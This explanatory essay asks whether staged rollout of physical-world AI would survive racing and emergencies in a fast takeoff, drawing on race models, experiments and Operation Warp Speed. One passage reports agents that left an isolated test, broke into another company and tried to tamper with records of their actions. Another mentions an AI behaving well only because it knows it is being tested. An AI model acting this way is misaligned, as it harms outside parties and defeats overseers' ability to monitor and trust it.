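# Would staged rollout of physical-world AI survive competition and emergency in a fast takeoff?

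## What staged rollout does, and what a fast takeoff would do to it

Staged rollout means releasing a new system in steps of growing size, and starting each step only after someone has examined the results of the last. Drug developers give a new compound to a few dozen volunteers before they give it to thousands. Software companies send an update to a small share of their servers before the rest, and robotaxi operators usually start service in part of a city before expanding to all of it. They do this because some faults appear only in use, and a fault does less harm while few people are using the product.

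Staged rollout matters especially for physical-world AI, AI that controls vehicles, robots, laboratories, industrial plants, power grids or weapons. The practice developed in industries whose products improve over years. Many researchers now think AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or a few years. AI laboratories, firms and states would then have to decide whether to keep their trials small and slow just when they had the most to lose by waiting, because rivals were racing or an emergency was under way.

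### From pilot to fleet

In a staged rollout, a company that hopes to put a million household robots into homes starts with a pilot, a stage kept small to limit the harm from a failure. It might place ten robots in ten homes for a hundred days. The pilot ends with a gate, the decision whether to move to the next stage, which depends on whether the robots pass a stated test. The company might have committed to continuing only if no robot injured anyone. If the robots pass, a thousand households get one, and another gate follows. If they fail, the company takes them back, looks for the fault and runs the pilot again.

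Once a fleet exists, every software update makes it a slightly new system, which needs its own trial. The first small share of the fleet to receive the update is called the canary, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guidance chapter for engineers who run large online services, describes the procedure. Engineers send a small part of the traffic to the new version and the rest to the old one, which serves as the control. They compare the two on a few measures, such as the share of requests that fail. They go ahead with the release if the canary does about as well as the control, but pause and roll back to the old version if it does clearly worse. Testing beforehand cannot replace this trial, because a test environment never quite matches the real one and no set of tests covers every situation.

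A canary can still mislead. If it runs when traffic is light, it will miss a slowdown that appears only under heavy load. Noisy measures also raise false alarms, and Google warns that operators may respond by ignoring the canary process or switching it off.

Operators can roll back a website in minutes, but a robot deployment is harder to reverse. Reversing it means stopping the robots and undoing their effects once a fault appears. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research organisation for the safety of physical AI, doubt that operators can reliably do either. The effects are often permanent, since a software update cannot heal an injured person. Stopping can also be slow, because shutting down a fleet may mean sending people to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would let the maker stop every robot remotely, but it would also give attackers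 a way in. The less reversible a deployment is, the more its safety depends on what the developer learned before expanding it.

### What the developer gets from a stage

The most obvious benefit of staged rollout is that it limits the damage from a faulty release. In Google's worked example, a faulty release fails 20% of the requests it receives. Sending it to 5% of traffic instead of all of it cuts the overall failure rate from 20% to 1%. The limit holds even if nobody learns anything from the trial, but it assumes that the harm stays inside the trial. That is reasonable for a robot that drops a plate, and much less so for a laboratory robot that lets a pathogen escape.

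A stage also provides information about how the system behaves around real people, clutter and weather. The pause after it gives engineers time to repair faults, regulators time to write rules, and hospitals time to train their staff.

A rollout can have some of these benefits without the others. A company that shipped a million robots in one day would gather information faster than any pilot could, but it would have no cap on the damage and no time to use what it learned. If a company ran a small pilot and never read the reports, the pilot would only cap the damage. When someone proposes speeding up a rollout, it therefore helps to ask which benefits the faster rollout would give up.

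### The arithmetic of a clean pilot

A successful pilot provides less information than most people expect. If a serious event has not happened in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most about 3/n. The statistician Hanley published this rule in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death.

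Let p be the chance of a serious accident in one trial. The chance of getting through n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Even with only 20 trials, the approximation gives 15%, close to the exact figure of 14%.

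Ten household robots running for a hundred days accumulate 1,000 robot-days. If they have no serious accidents in that time, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000 robot-days. At that rate, a fleet of a million robots would have up to 3,000 serious accidents a day.

This is an upper bound, and the robot may be far safer, but the company cannot tell from the pilot whether it is. A robot with a true rate of one accident per 1,000 robot-days, or a thousand a day across the full fleet, would still get through such a pilot without an accident about 37% of the time. When Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published surgical series in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a major vascular injury, the upper bounds ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

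The same rule shows why a rollout grows in steps. After n robot-days without a serious accident, the bound allows about 30 serious accidents in a next stage ten times as large, whatever n is. The worst case is therefore a few dozen accidents per stage for a developer who expands tenfold each time, but thousands per day for one who jumps from the pilot to the full fleet.

Testing for rare harms requires very large trials. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. To show a death rate no worse than 1.09 per 100 million miles, roughly that of American drivers at the time, the cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death, according to the trade article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. That distance is 3 divided by the death rate.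 Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not supply enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

Even these figures overstate the evidence for the robots' safety, because the rule assumes independent trials. Ten robots running the same software in similar flats will tend to make the same mistakes, so their 1,000 robot-days provide less evidence than 1,000 independent tests. The count also excludes any harm that appears only after the pilot ends.

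### How fast is fast?

"Takeoff" usually means the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last: decades or centuries for a slow one, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later defined takeoff by economic growth, calling it slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Anything faster would be very unusual. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, found only two apparent cases of a comparable jump in the historical estimates, both before 3000 BC.

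A drawback of the growth definition here is that it mixes the speed of AI progress with the speed of rollout, since output rises only after people put the new systems to work. If every developer tested slowly, takeoff would count as slow even if the AI in the laboratories was improving very fast.

More recent work mostly measures research speed or capability. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, describe an acceleration that packs years of AI advances into months or less. AI systems do AI research, which produces better AI systems, which do more of it. This loop speeds up if the growth in research labour outruns the rising difficulty of new discoveries, and fades if it doesn't. On estimates from historical data, it does outrun it. If those estimates held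 after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are thin and that a shortage of computing power might break the loop.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a broader measure and argues that a century of technological progress, across all fields, could happen in under ten years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the dates of particular milestones, such as the full automation of coding and superintelligence, so takeoff can be measured as the time between them. None of these measures tracks deployment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical capability, operational deployment and the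 transformation of society. A laboratory could advance rapidly in technical capability while operational deployment had barely begun.

"Fast" here means months to a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. A takeoff of minutes to days leaves no time for a pilot, and one of several decades leaves time for many. In between, pilots are possible, but the technology advances a lot while they run. At ten times today's pace, a six-month pilot spans what would now be five years of progress, so a robot may be several generations out of date by the time it passes its gate. Software teams face the same problem on a smaller scale. Google observes that a team releasing a new version every day cannot run each canary for a week if it runs only one at a time.

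### Pressure, and what gives way

Competition is one of two reasons that waiting can be dangerous, since a rival may get ahead. Alt and colleagues expect arms races to give countries an incentive to deploy unsafe physical AI long before anyone has robust safeguards for it. Chan and colleagues add that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect could push its rivals to act first.

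Emergency pressure comes from harm already under way, such as a pandemic, a war or an attack. Delay then harms people even if nobody is racing. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each recipient. Rivals who trust each other's promises can ease competitive pressure by agreeing to wait, but their agreement would not stop a pandemic from spreading. A war creates both kinds of pressure.

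The mildest way for a developer to give in to either pressure is to overlap the stages, starting the large trial before the small one has finished but still collecting the evidence from both. The American vaccine programme Operation Warp Speed did this in 2020. Overlapping weakens the limit on damage and leaves less time to react, but in principle it preserves the information from each stage. In practice, some of that information may be lost too. Google advises against running several canary deployments at once, because the effects of one change can contaminate the readings for another.

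Shortening a stage reduces the information it provides. A company that halves its pilot to 500 robot-days doubles the bound, to 6 accidents per 1,000 robot-days. Skipping a stage means going to wide use without ever collecting the evidence that stage would have provided. A skipped stage and an overlapped one can look the same from outside for months, because the robots are already in wide use in both cases. They differ in whether anyone is still running the trial and whether a bad result would still stop the deployment.

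### An AI that means well and makes mistakes

The dispute about stages is clearest under the generous assumption that the AI tries to do what its operators want but is sometimes wrong about the world. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as a humanoid robot that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table, or a swarm of robots that run people over while trying to free themselves from a jam. It also describes the "reality gap", the persistent difficulty of getting a model trained in simulation to behave as intended outside it.

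The main concern in the Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* is robots that do very well in evaluations and then cause unexpected harm in the world. A small pilot is likely to miss the faults behind that harm, and a million robots with the same software will share them. Frequent failures are less of a concern because developers will have to fix them to have a product to sell. The paper puts the success rate of current general-purpose robot models at around 80% to 90% in controlled tests.

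The premise excludes an AI that behaves well during the pilot because it knows it is in one. A clean record from such a system would prove little, however long the pilot lasted. Real systems may not fit this premise. Chan and colleagues report that about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test, coordinated with one another, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Still, if staged rollout would not survive even with a well-intentioned AI, it is very unlikely to survive with an ill-intentioned one.

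People who grant the premise still disagree about what would happen. Some expect competition to eliminate the stages, because a developer who pauses would lose the market or the battlefield to one who does not. Others think developers could overlap the stages and finish much sooner without losing the evidence each stage provides. Some think that in a real emergency, delay would kill more people than a faulty system would, so completing the full sequence would be a mistake. And some doubt that AI could advance faster than it can be tested, since building factories, setting up supply chains and running experiments take time however capable the AI planning them is.

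## The view that racing strips the stages away

Each robot maker might rush its testing even if all of them would prefer the whole industry to test slowly. A company that keeps its pilot tests long while its rivals shorten theirs loses customers to them, and the public is hardly safer, because the rivals' robots are already in use. If every company reasons this way, the stages get shorter across the industry.

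Researchers have been building formal models of this argument since at least 2013. In most of them, the argument holds only under some conditions.

### How far rivals cut

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

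A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which is an expected loss of ε/n. Teams keep lowering safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is above 1, they take full precautions.

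For two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 1, this gives s = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. Both teams would do better if both took full precautions, which would give each an expected payoff of 0.5. But that outcome is unstable, because a team that slightly reduces its precautions gains twice what it loses.

Five such teams would settle at s = 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. With two teams, however, halving the enmity between them restores full safety. So does doubling μ, which makes skill matter more relative to corner-cutting.

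More knowledge makes this race more dangerous. If each of the two rivals learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds, because a team that knows it is weak can compete only by taking risks. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team wins but can be only as cautious as its lead allows, and with these numbers the chance of disaster is again two-thirds. Adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous too, but it makes the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak team that takes risks is then less likely to come first.

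Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that the number of firms matters. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

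### When developers can respond to each other

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and never see what the others chose, whereas actual developers can watch each other and change course. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon backed the idea. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether profit-seeking firms could slow down without a government making them.

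Two firms choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing at full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. The threshold represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations. For staged rollout, it can represent the level of capability that completed trials have cleared.

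There is no risk of disaster while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm goes above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The risk per unit of time stays the same or rises as that firm goes further above the threshold. Before any disaster, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

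In the simplest case, the risk is λ everywhere above the threshold, and two equal firms start on the threshold. If both race, each firm's profits grow at rate α − β. If both move up with the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at only g(α − β), but the risk is zero. Pacing therefore lowers each firm's profit growth rate by (1 − g)(α − β) and its risk by λ.

When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), no equilibrium keeps the firms pacing permanently. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither firm can improve on by changing only its own.) In this range, however, both firms are better off if both race than if both pace, because the model counts only their profits and leaves out the harm to everyone else.

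The trap described at the start of this section appears when the risk is higher. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever the leader does. By slowing down, the leader loses (1 − g)α in growth, which is more than it would lose if both firms paced. If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both firms would be better off if both paced, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. Joint racing and joint pacing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

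When the risk exceeds (1 − g)α, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival does not. Permanent racing is then no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the range where both outcomes are possible, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. Each of two equal firms would earn 0.40 times its initial profits by pacing and 0.345 times by racing. A firm with a small lead would earn 0.340 times its initial profits if it slowed down while its rival kept racing. Compared with racing, both firms would gain about 16% by slowing together, but a leader that slowed first would lose about 1.5%.

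A fast takeoff makes the trap harder to avoid. Both cutoffs depend on how far top speed exceeds the rate of safety progress, and that gap widens if AI research speeds up while a hundred-day pilot still takes a hundred days. Racing firms would then also rise further above the threshold each month, which makes racing riskier for them. Under Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions, the incentive to grow outweighs this added risk, so racing becomes easier to sustain as safety progress slows relative to top speed.

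Even firms that would pace themselves from a good starting point may keep racing from a bad one. Capabilities above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, much as a fleet already in people's homes does. If the firms are far past the threshold, pausing would leave them exposed for a long time, so they do better to race on. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by the same economists, a firm that stops cannot start again, and when risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does. If the firms see each other's progress poorly, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will quit.

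Secrecy makes pacing harder in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* too. Firms there are deterred from racing because a rival would start racing as soon as it saw one break away. But rivals see only what a firm has deployed, and its internal models may be well ahead. If deployment lags development by a time L, a firm can race unnoticed for that long and build a lead of (1 − g)L that its rival never closes. With the numbers above and a constant risk, a firm that broke away would earn 0.345 if its rival noticed at once and 0.417 if it never noticed. A firm earns 0.40 by pacing, so pacing holds only if the lag is short enough. If the risk is above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold at any lag.

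Armstrong and colleagues found that information raised the danger in a one-off race, where teams learn how strong everyone is. That knowledge leads weak teams to gamble and a narrow leader to hurry. In the continuing race, information lowers the danger because firms learn what their rival is doing and can punish it. A developer deciding whether to keep its rollout stages needs to know that its competitors are still keeping theirs, because knowing only that they are close behind may just make it hurry.

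### People in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people recruited online play a racing game for money. Each of the 340 people who completed the experiment played a company competing with one other company.

In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. If both choose Safe, they earn 1 point each, and if both choose Unsafe, they earn 2 each. If they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever has taken more steps at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie split the prize.

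Unsafe pays better in every round, whatever the other player does. But at the end of the race, the winner may suffer a setback that wipes out all their earnings from it. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine, with a maximum of 60%, would face a 20% chance. If the players tie, each faces their own risk, and a player who loses faces none.

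For players who never change their choice, the expected points work out as follows.

| Player's choice, rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe, Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 60%, a player does best by matching a rival who always makes the same choice. Against Safe, choosing Safe earns 59 points instead of 48.6, and against Unsafe, choosing Unsafe earns 27.2 instead of 5.4. Either mutual caution or mutual recklessness can therefore persist, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Even at 90%, Unsafe is slightly better against a rival who always chooses Unsafe.

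Players can also mix Safe and Unsafe choices, which makes caution more fragile because half a step is enough to win. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds takes the whole prize. With a maximum risk of 60%, that player's chance of a setback is under 7%, and the expected payoff is about 103 points instead of 59.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but after the first round both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. The 10% group, which they added later, chose it 64% of the time. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to affect how often they chose Unsafe, but found no link.

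The finding in the paper's title came from a later, exploratory analysis. After both players chose Safe in a round, each step a player was ahead was associated with roughly a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, so players who were behind took more risks. The evidence is thin. The effect was barely statistically significant, lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices, and was weakly reversed in a simpler regression.

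The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the same analysis, a player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had about 80% higher odds of choosing it next. This result is uncertain because the analysis the researchers had planned in advance found a smaller, borderline significant effect, and the rivals' moves were not randomly assigned. If the pattern is real, people cut safety mostly because they see someone else cutting it, and one defector could be enough to lead the rest of an industry to do the same.

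### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models, most of them small, cheap versions, play this game in pairs. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for its Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human figure of 56%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

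These averages combine quite different strategies. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. The Gemini models also chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, but GPT-5-nano chose it 12% to 15% of the time at every risk level. At each level, individual people's rates of choosing Unsafe covered nearly the whole range, while each model's stayed within a fairly narrow band.

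Pham and colleagues gave the models six descriptions of the company's executive, from very cautious to very bold. Switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a developer let such a model decide when to move to the next stage, the decision might mostly reflect the attitude to risk that the developer had written into the prompt.

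Larger races did not clearly support the idea that more rivals mean less safety. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. But the payoffs changed with the number of players, and each setting had only ten races.

It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game, because the researchers tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among them. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The experiment provides little evidence about how a capable AI system would run a real rollout, but it does show that handing the decision to a model would not reliably make that decision safer or more reckless.

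### Letting a rival go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds a benefit to waiting, which so far has had only disadvantages. A firm that waits can learn from its rival's mistakes. In the paper's model, two firms each have a technology that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its technology in the first period, or test it privately in that period and decide in the second whether to release it. Private tests give an imperfect signal, whereas a release shows everyone whether the product is safe. The firm that releases first wins a larger share of the market. Because the two technologies are similar, one firm's release also provides evidence about the safety of the other's product.

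A robot maker in this position could let a competitor put a thousand robots into homes and learn from the results without paying for its own pilot. If both firms hope to do this, both may wait. Choi and colleagues find that the outcome depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. When this is fairly unlikely, firms release earlier than would maximise their joint profits. When it is more likely, they wait for each other and release later than would maximise those profits. When it is very likely, neither firm releases early, which is also what they would have agreed on together.

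Choi and colleagues find that, overall, a premature race is more likely when rival firms' technologies are similar. Similarity gives a firm some reason to wait, since it can learn more from its rival's release. But it also makes it likelier that if one product is safe, both are, and a firm gains from going first when both are safe. Fear of missing out can also make a premature race more likely. When a firm would learn more from its private tests than from watching its rival, the rival's early release makes it keener to release early itself. Two firms may then rush only because each expects the other to.

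The model assumes a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after the first period and that the harm then stops. This assumption fits a chatbot better than a robot fleet, although Choi and colleagues suggest their framework also applies to self-driving cars. Lasting injuries make an early release more harmful to the public, and firms may bear only part of that harm. A firm that treats a rival's release as a free pilot also depends on what the rival reports.

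### How much of the hurry comes from the race

Developers might hurry even without a race, because they are impatient for the benefits or bear too little of the danger they create. Gan (2026) tries to separate these causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe would destroy what every lab stands to gain, so a lab that speeds up bears only part of the danger it adds. Speeding up also improves the lab's chances of winning a commercial prize, and Gan calls the competition for this prize the contest.

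Gan starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project in which AI, developed at full speed, goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field within 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan calculates that if the labs instead adopted a common pace that maximised their joint payoff, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

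Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap between these two probabilities. Removing it closes less of the gap if the lab is first made to count all of the danger, because a lab that counts only a third of it treats every gain from speed, including the gain from the contest, as if it were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

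These percentages are a weak measurement of how much the contest contributes. Gan assumed the 18 months, then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to go that fast. The contest's share is therefore whatever impatience and shared danger do not explain. For a transition shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed behaviour. The calculation does give good reason to think that impatience and shared danger could not produce such a race on their own.

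Gan finds that if a single lab adopts the common pace, its rivals slow down part of the way, so the industry gets only some of the benefit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that rivals ease off when one firm can credibly commit to caution. In both models, one developer's caution does some good, though far less than a rule that binds everyone would.

### From research speed to the size of a pilot

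None of these models includes a pilot in the sense used here. Developers choose how much precaution to take, how fast to do research or when to release, but not how many robots to put into how many homes. A laboratory could race ahead in research while keeping its robots in ten flats. Choi and colleagues come closest, but the firms in their model either release a product or don't. They cannot start with a small trial, or begin a large one while the small one is still running.

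In the models, safety also mainly slows a developer down. Early pilots that expose frequent failures often speed a product up, so competition gives a company little reason to skip them. But the long, uneventful trials meant to detect rare accidents take months and, if all goes well, yield no information that helps the company sell robots. If racing does eliminate stages, it will probably eliminate these trials.

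The strongest counterargument within the models is that high shared risk favours restraint. Firms that expect a disaster to ruin them all have a reason to hold back even when a rival does not. That may well apply to a laboratory robot that could release a pathogen, but it applies much less to a household robot that injures its owner, because rivals' profits survive and may even grow. In that case restraint has to come from the maker's own losses, such as lawsuits and lost customers. In the human experiment, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no visible difference, which gives some reason to doubt that private losses would produce restraint.

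Firms would also have to know that the risk was high. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly how dangerous it is to go above the threshold, but a robot maker learns this partly from its pilots. A short pilot with no accidents is still consistent with a wide range of accident rates, and an optimistic company will assume a low one and see little reason to wait. Cutting a stage short can therefore leave firms without the evidence that would have persuaded them all to slow down.

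Physical deployment has the advantage of being harder to hide than research. A company can train a powerful model in secret, but it can hardly put 10,000 robots on public streets without its competitors noticing. Rivals who have agreed to keep their trials small could therefore spot a breach quickly, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, quick detection makes restraint sustainable. Military robots and machines inside a company's own factories are easier to conceal, so the pressure to cut stages is likely to be harder to resist there.

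## The view that stages can overlap without being lost: Operation Warp Speed

In most racing models, precautions take time, so a developer in a hurry has to give some of them up. A more hopeful view is that the developer could save the time elsewhere, because much of a staged rollout is spent waiting without gathering evidence, such as in the months between the end of one trial and the start of the next.

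The best evidence for this view comes from Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. The government launched it in May 2020 and aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues note in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* that a new vaccine usually takes ten years or more, but Americans received their first doses on 14 December 2020, seven months after the launch. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that the programme's vaccines prevented 235,000 deaths in the United States in their first ten months.

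### Where the months went

Developers normally test a vaccine on people in three phases. Phase 1 usually involves fewer than 100 healthy volunteers, phase 2 up to several hundred, and phase 3 often thousands. The Department of Defense's *Operation Warp Speed Accelerated Vaccine Process*, a one-page chart from 2020, compares a typical schedule of 73 months with a planned one of 14 months. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the US Congress's audit office, explains in more detail how the companies saved time.

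Some of the time saved came before any volunteer received a dose. All six companies in the programme had experience with a platform, a way of making vaccines in which only the part specific to the virus changes, so they could draw on safety data from earlier vaccines of the same kind. One company already had more than ten animal toxicology studies on its platform and did no separate ones for COVID-19. At least half of the companies began phase 1 before finishing some of their animal studies, relying on data from related vaccines or running the studies alongside the human trials.

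The human trials overlapped too. By January 2021, five companies had started phase 3, all before their phase 1 trials were over. A phase 1 trial follows its volunteers long after their last dose, so a company can look at the early results, start the larger trial and keep watching the first group. According to *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, a fact sheet from the US health department (HHS), Moderna began phase 1 on 16 March 2020 and phase 3 on 27 July, and Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, went from phase 1 to phase 3 in two months.

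The gaps between trials also shrank. One company told GAO that it would normally spend about six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but took three weeks for COVID-19. Phase 3 went faster because it was large. A trial needs enough infections to compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones, and 30,000 volunteers produce those infections sooner than 3,000 would, especially during an epidemic.

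Meanwhile the companies were already manufacturing. Gary Disbrow, who led the federal agency that funds emergency medicines, said waiting for phase 3 results would have delayed the start of production by six to eight months, as BNN Bloomberg's *Covid-19 vaccine push lacks a key ingredient* reported. The last time saving came at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, which granted Pfizer authorization three weeks after the company applied on 20 November.

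Most of these changes kept the same evidence but changed its timing. A three-week review covers the same data as a six-month one, but reviewers have less time to notice something odd. At least one step was skipped, however. A company told GAO that it had not taken the time to find the smallest effective dose. It chose a tolerable dose that was likely to work, accepted that people might get more than they needed, and postponed the search for a lower one.

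### Buying time with money

Companies normally test in sequence partly to save money. Two of them told GAO that each phase is expensive and shows whether the next is worth paying for. A company that starts phase 3 early, or builds a production line before it has the results, may waste hundreds of millions of dollars on a vaccine that fails.

The government took over much of that risk. HHS said that doing the steps at the same time raises the financial risk, "but not the product risk". *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*, Simunaci's article for the Defense Department, reports that the programme paid to produce five of its six candidates while they were still in testing. If a vaccine failed, the government would throw the doses away.

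Operation Warp Speed lost some of these bets. HHS announced up to $1.2 billion for AstraZeneca's vaccine and about $2 billion for one from Sanofi and GSK, but the FDA never authorized either. The losses were small compared with the cost of a delay. D'Souza and colleagues report that most accounts put the programme's budget at $18 billion, and they cite a forecast that the pandemic was costing the country $26 billion a day.

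The money also paid for variety, which made it easier to let a candidate fail. D'Souza and colleagues illustrate this with a model of 20 vaccines in development. The four most promising each had a 28.8% chance of success. If their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would work was 1 − (1 − 0.288)⁴, or 74%. But three of the four used the same method, and a flaw in the method would sink all three, so the chance was really 63%. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA vaccine, which had only a 21.6% chance by itself, raised the total to 66%. (An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that cause the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus.)

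Government contracts also reduced the competitive pressure on vaccine companies, because a company that came second in 2020 still had a buyer for its doses.

The HHS principle is convincing for factories, since a dose in a warehouse cannot hurt anyone, but it is less convincing for overlapping trials. Volunteers who joined phase 3 early took a larger risk, because the companies knew less about the vaccine than they would have after completing phase 1. More funding also cannot shorten follow-up, since it takes six months to learn what happens to people six months after a dose.

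### What the companies still had to show

All six companies collected safety and antibody data from a small group before they began large trials, as they would have done without a pandemic. Russia and China released vaccines before they had phase 3 results. The United States authorized its first two vaccines, from Pfizer and Moderna, based on phase 3 trials that found both to be about 95% effective. Pfizer had expanded its trial to 44,000 people. FDA officials told Congress in *Examining Our COVID-19 Response* (2021) that outside experts had also reviewed the evidence for each of the first three vaccines through a public advisory process.

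Companies could still pause their trials. AstraZeneca paused its trials worldwide in early September 2020, days after its American phase 3 trial began, because a British volunteer developed neurological symptoms. The British trial resumed within a week, but the American one did not restart until 23 October. Johnson & Johnson paused its trial for about eleven days in October after a 25-year-old man who had received the vaccine developed a blood clot in a vein that drains the brain. Investigators found no clear link to the vaccine, and the trial resumed.

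The evidence was still thinner than usual. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, expected a COVID-19 vaccine to reach emergency authorization with a quarter to a half of the usual person-years of safety follow-up, according to Pink Sheet's *EUA For COVID-19 Vaccine Would Mean Fewer Patient-Years Of Follow-Up*. The BMJ article *Covid-19 vaccines* reports that the main trials before approval lasted a median of 23 months for six earlier vaccines, each the first against its disease. The first phase 3 trials of COVID-19 vaccines also left out pregnant women and most children.

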